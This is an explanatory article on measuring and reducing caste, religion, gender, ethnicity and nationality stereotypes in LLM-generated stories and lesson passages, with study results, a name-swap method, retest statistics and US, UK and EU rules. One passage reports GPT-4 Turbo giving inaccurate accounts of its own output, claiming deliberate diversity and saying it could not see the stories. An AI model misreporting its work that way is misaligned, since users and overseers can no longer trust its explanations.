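*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* used GPT-4 Turbo to write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts asked for a story. Others included the stories written so far and asked for "another story" or "a different story". The researchers recorded the caste or religion in each story and compared each group's share of the stories with census figures.

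Without a request for variety, birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh overrepresented General castes (those outside the official lists of disadvantaged groups) by 54 percentage points. With a request, the excess was still as high as 43 points. In Odisha, the excess was 34 points without a request. Asking for "another" story there pushed General castes below their real share, while asking for "a different" one left them above it. The stories also overrepresented Hindus in all four states, and neither request made much difference in three of them.

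Two words this similar can unexpectedly produce opposite errors, so a publisher has to test the exact wording it plans to use.

The requests never mentioned caste or religion, though, so the model could satisfy them by changing other details of a wedding story, such as the weather. The study is good evidence that vague requests for variety are unreliable, at least with GPT-4 Turbo. A direct instruction to vary the families' castes might have worked better.

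### Giving a model its own explanation

A more elaborate method gives a model its own explanation of why its characters were unbalanced. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, three models wrote batches of 24 very short stories about people in each of 25 fields of work. The researchers counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, gave each model its counts and asked it to explain them. They then added the explanation to a new prompt that asked for balance.

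With four ethnic groups and two genders, a perfectly balanced batch has three characters from each of eight groups. The table shows roughly how many characters per batch came from the most common and least common groups:

| Model | Plain request for balance | Request plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.4 and 1.5 | 3.9 and 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.4 and 1.8 | 3.9 and 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0 and 2.0 | 5.4 and 1.9 |

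Claude and Llama improved considerably, but GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, which may be partly because of the explanations it gave. In one, it attributed the uneven counts to a deliberate effort at diversity, and in another, it wrote that it could not see the stories.

The results for gender alone were mixed. In Claude's stories, the share of fields with exactly 12 women and 12 men rose from 44% with no request to 64% with the plain request and 84% with the explanation. Llama's share was higher with the plain request (84%) than with the explanation (68%). GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 40% with no request to 32% with the explanation, because women now outnumbered men in the other 68% of fields.

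It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the better ethnic balance. The final prompt specified balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request did not, and those three words alone could have evened out the eight groups.

Headcounts do not measure characters' traits or roles, so balanced headcounts do not prove that those are balanced too. In the published examples from Llama, a Mexican baker called Juan makes croissants before the fix. After the fix, a Mexican-American baker called Carlos makes empanadas, Rohan sells chicken tikka masala, and a Nigerian caterer called Nneoma cooks jollof rice. These are only a few stories, and the earlier ones also included a Japanese sushi chef.

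Claude's descriptions of people changed somewhat. Its frequent words for Asian and Pacific Islander characters went from "patient" and "explained" to "optimized" and "led". The study doesn't give matching figures for the other groups, so it's unclear whether the gap between groups narrowed.

### Swapping two students

An editor can find out which details depend on a nationality by exchanging two students' names and homes and leaving everything else alone. Here is an invented pair:

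"Lin lives in Chengdu. She gets up at five to revise for the gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and classmates photograph her neat notes. On Sundays she makes dumplings with her grandmother."

"Emma lives in Ohio. She started a robotics club after an argument with her physics teacher. When its first robot caught fire, she persuaded everyone to build another. On Sundays she plays softball."

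After the swap, Emma is the one with the neat notes and Lin runs the robotics club:

| Detail | How it reads after the swap | What the editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| the gaokao | wrong, since schools in Ohio don't prepare pupils for it | leave it with Lin |
| early mornings, neat notes | natural | give them to either girl |
| the argument, the club, the second robot | natural, though some readers may be surprised | give them to either girl |
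| dumplings with a grandmother | natural | keep them, as long as Lin does other things too |
| softball | possible, but less typical of Chengdu | leave it with Emma or choose another sport |

After characters' nationalities are swapped, a detail may seem odd because it is factually wrong, such as a student in Ohio preparing for the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. But if a reader finds it odd that a Chinese girl argues with her teacher, the reaction probably comes from the reader's own expectations and is no reason to undo the swap. Someone who knows both places can usually tell the difference.

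The best version of this pair mixes the traits across both profiles. Lin's can keep the gaokao and the dumplings and add running the robotics club, while Emma's includes taking neat notes and playing softball. Lin's profile is still recognisably set in Chengdu, but it no longer makes Lin the studious one of the two.

Swapping every pair in a series would only reverse the stereotype, making Americans the disciplined ones. A publisher can instead assign traits before the model writes the passages. If it plans 200 passages for each nationality, it could pick 80 at random from each set and ask for a disciplined pupil in those. If the model follows the instruction, the share of passages with a disciplined pupil will be close to 40% for every nationality. The model will still choose the other details, so those need checking as usual.

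Changing labels without changing the details around them causes new errors. In one of Llama's rebalanced stories, Chef Jamal is a woman, although Jamal is normally a man's name. In the Indian wedding stories, couples from different caste groups were much more common than in reality. The rate was roughly what would result from choosing each partner's caste group separately. With three equally common groups, that would make two-thirds of couples mixed. This would mislead pupils in a lesson about Indian society, though it may be a pleasant message for a story.

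Attempts at variety can also leave out what is specific to a culture. The more varied death stories from Odisha described rituals as "tribal" without naming a tribe. An editor does something similar by deleting every detail that fails the swap. Without the gaokao or Chengdu, Lin's name would be the only Chinese detail left.

### Testing the revision

Rereading edited lessons is enough to confirm that the edits were made, but testing a new prompt requires generating new passages from both the new prompt and the old one. The old prompt is needed for comparison because the differences picked out in the first check were the largest of many, so they were partly due to chance and would tend to shrink in a second sample even if nothing had changed.

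The publisher should therefore send both prompts over the same few days, in random order, and measure both sets in the same way. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Disciplined Chinese pupils | Disciplined American pupils | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| old prompt | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 points |
| new prompt | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 points |

The gap shrank by 30 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the new prompt clearly helped. The remaining gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so it could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20.

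A small retest can easily make a revision look successful. With 50 passages per group, the same 10-point gap would have a margin of error of 19 points. It would not be statistically significant, and a careless reader might conclude that the stereotype had gone, even though the true gap could be as large as 29 points. It is better to decide in advance how large a gap is tolerable, say 15 points, and to pass a prompt only if the gap plus its margin of error is below that limit, which is a test the new prompt in the table would fail.

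Trying ten wordings on one set of topics and reporting the best result would also overstate how well the chosen wording works. That wording needs a final test on passages that weren't used to choose it.

A gap can close for bad reasons as well, so the retest has to cover more than the original finding:

| Possible side effect | What to compare between the old and new passages |
|---|---|
| nobody is disciplined any more | the rate for each group, as well as the gap |
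| "methodical" has replaced "disciplined" | all words and attributes, in a new open search |
| Indian pupils are now the disciplined ones | the same attribute for all six nationalities |
| pupils no longer seem to come from anywhere | how often a reader can identify the nationality |
| the model refuses more requests | the number of usable passages for each group |
| the passages teach less or read worse | teachers' judgements, made without knowing which prompt was used |

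Quality is the hardest of these to measure well. In the study of model explanations, the researchers read 1,200 stories and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for coherence and for following the prompt, so the ratings couldn't show a loss of quality. Many of the stories were also only about a sentence long, which left little room for mistakes.

Teachers could instead read an old and a new passage on the same topic, unlabelled and in random order, and say which they would use. If they chose the new one in 30 of 60 pairs, the true rate of preference for the new passages could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. That result would rule out a large decline in quality but not a moderate one.

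### The withdrawn US guidance

The U.S. Department of Education's *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued in November 2024, explained how existing civil rights laws apply when schools use AI. K-12 Dive reported that it was the first such resource from the department's civil rights office and contained 21 examples of possible discrimination. In one, a program wrongly flags English learners' essays as AI-written. In another, software trained on a school's biased discipline records gives Black students high risk scores.

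The office often looked for different treatment based on race or national origin by asking whether the school treated a student differently from a similar student of another group, whether it had a legitimate reason for doing so, and whether that was the real reason.

The first question applies easily to feedback that changes with a student's stated race, as in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. It is harder to apply to a reading passage about a disciplined Chinese pupil, because every child in the class gets the same passage. The guidance's examples under race and national origin are all about how schools treat students and parents, not how lessons describe people.

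On 3 December 2026, the department announced it was rescinding 118 guidance documents. Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported that the AI document was among them. Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, reported that the department called the documents "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said rescinding them would curb "federal micromanagement" and empower state and local leaders. The department objected that another of the documents, on school climate and racial disparities, promoted a political preference for diversity initiatives.

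Modan also reported an expert's warning that the withdrawal would confuse schools. The case for having such a document, according to the guidance, is that AI's ability to operate on a mass scale can create or contribute to discrimination.

"Micromanagement" is a strong word for guidance that had no force of law, but it did put a form of pressure on schools, because schools could see from its examples which complaints would probably lead to an investigation. Schools still have their duties under the civil rights laws, but they have lost an explanation of them. The loss is small for stereotypes in lesson texts, because the guidance hardly dealt with them.

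An earlier change may matter more. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the department would treat policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional. A school that buys a feedback tool seldom intends it to treat anyone worse, so evidence of a gap between groups would probably not be enough for federal action.

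The US Department of Education has made AI in education a priority for its grants. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, explains that the priority is a way to steer funding, not a regulation or mandate.

### Rules on the content of lessons

Some laws govern the content of teaching materials, though they were written for textbooks. California's Education Code bars school boards from adopting materials that reflect adversely on people because of their race, ethnicity or nationality, among other characteristics. It also calls for materials that portray the state's diversity accurately. A ban on adverse portrayals would probably not cover a compliment such as "disciplined", and a worksheet that a teacher generates the night before class never goes through adoption.

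Other laws deliberately exclude content from regulation. US federal regulations on sex discrimination neither require nor forbid particular textbooks. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 exempts curriculum content from its rules on discrimination by schools, but covers how schools teach it. The European Union's AI Act classes several educational uses as high-risk, including admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes and the detection of cheating in exams. A tool that marks essays could be classed as high-risk, but one that only drafts reading passages is not on the list.

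That leaves much of the responsibility with whoever buys or publishes the material. A school's contract can require the vendor to repeat the test in every language the school uses and whenever the underlying model changes. The contract should also require the vendor to report the number of texts tested and the rate for each group, because an assurance without those figures is hard to judge, as with Google's and MagicSchool's statements about behaviour plans.
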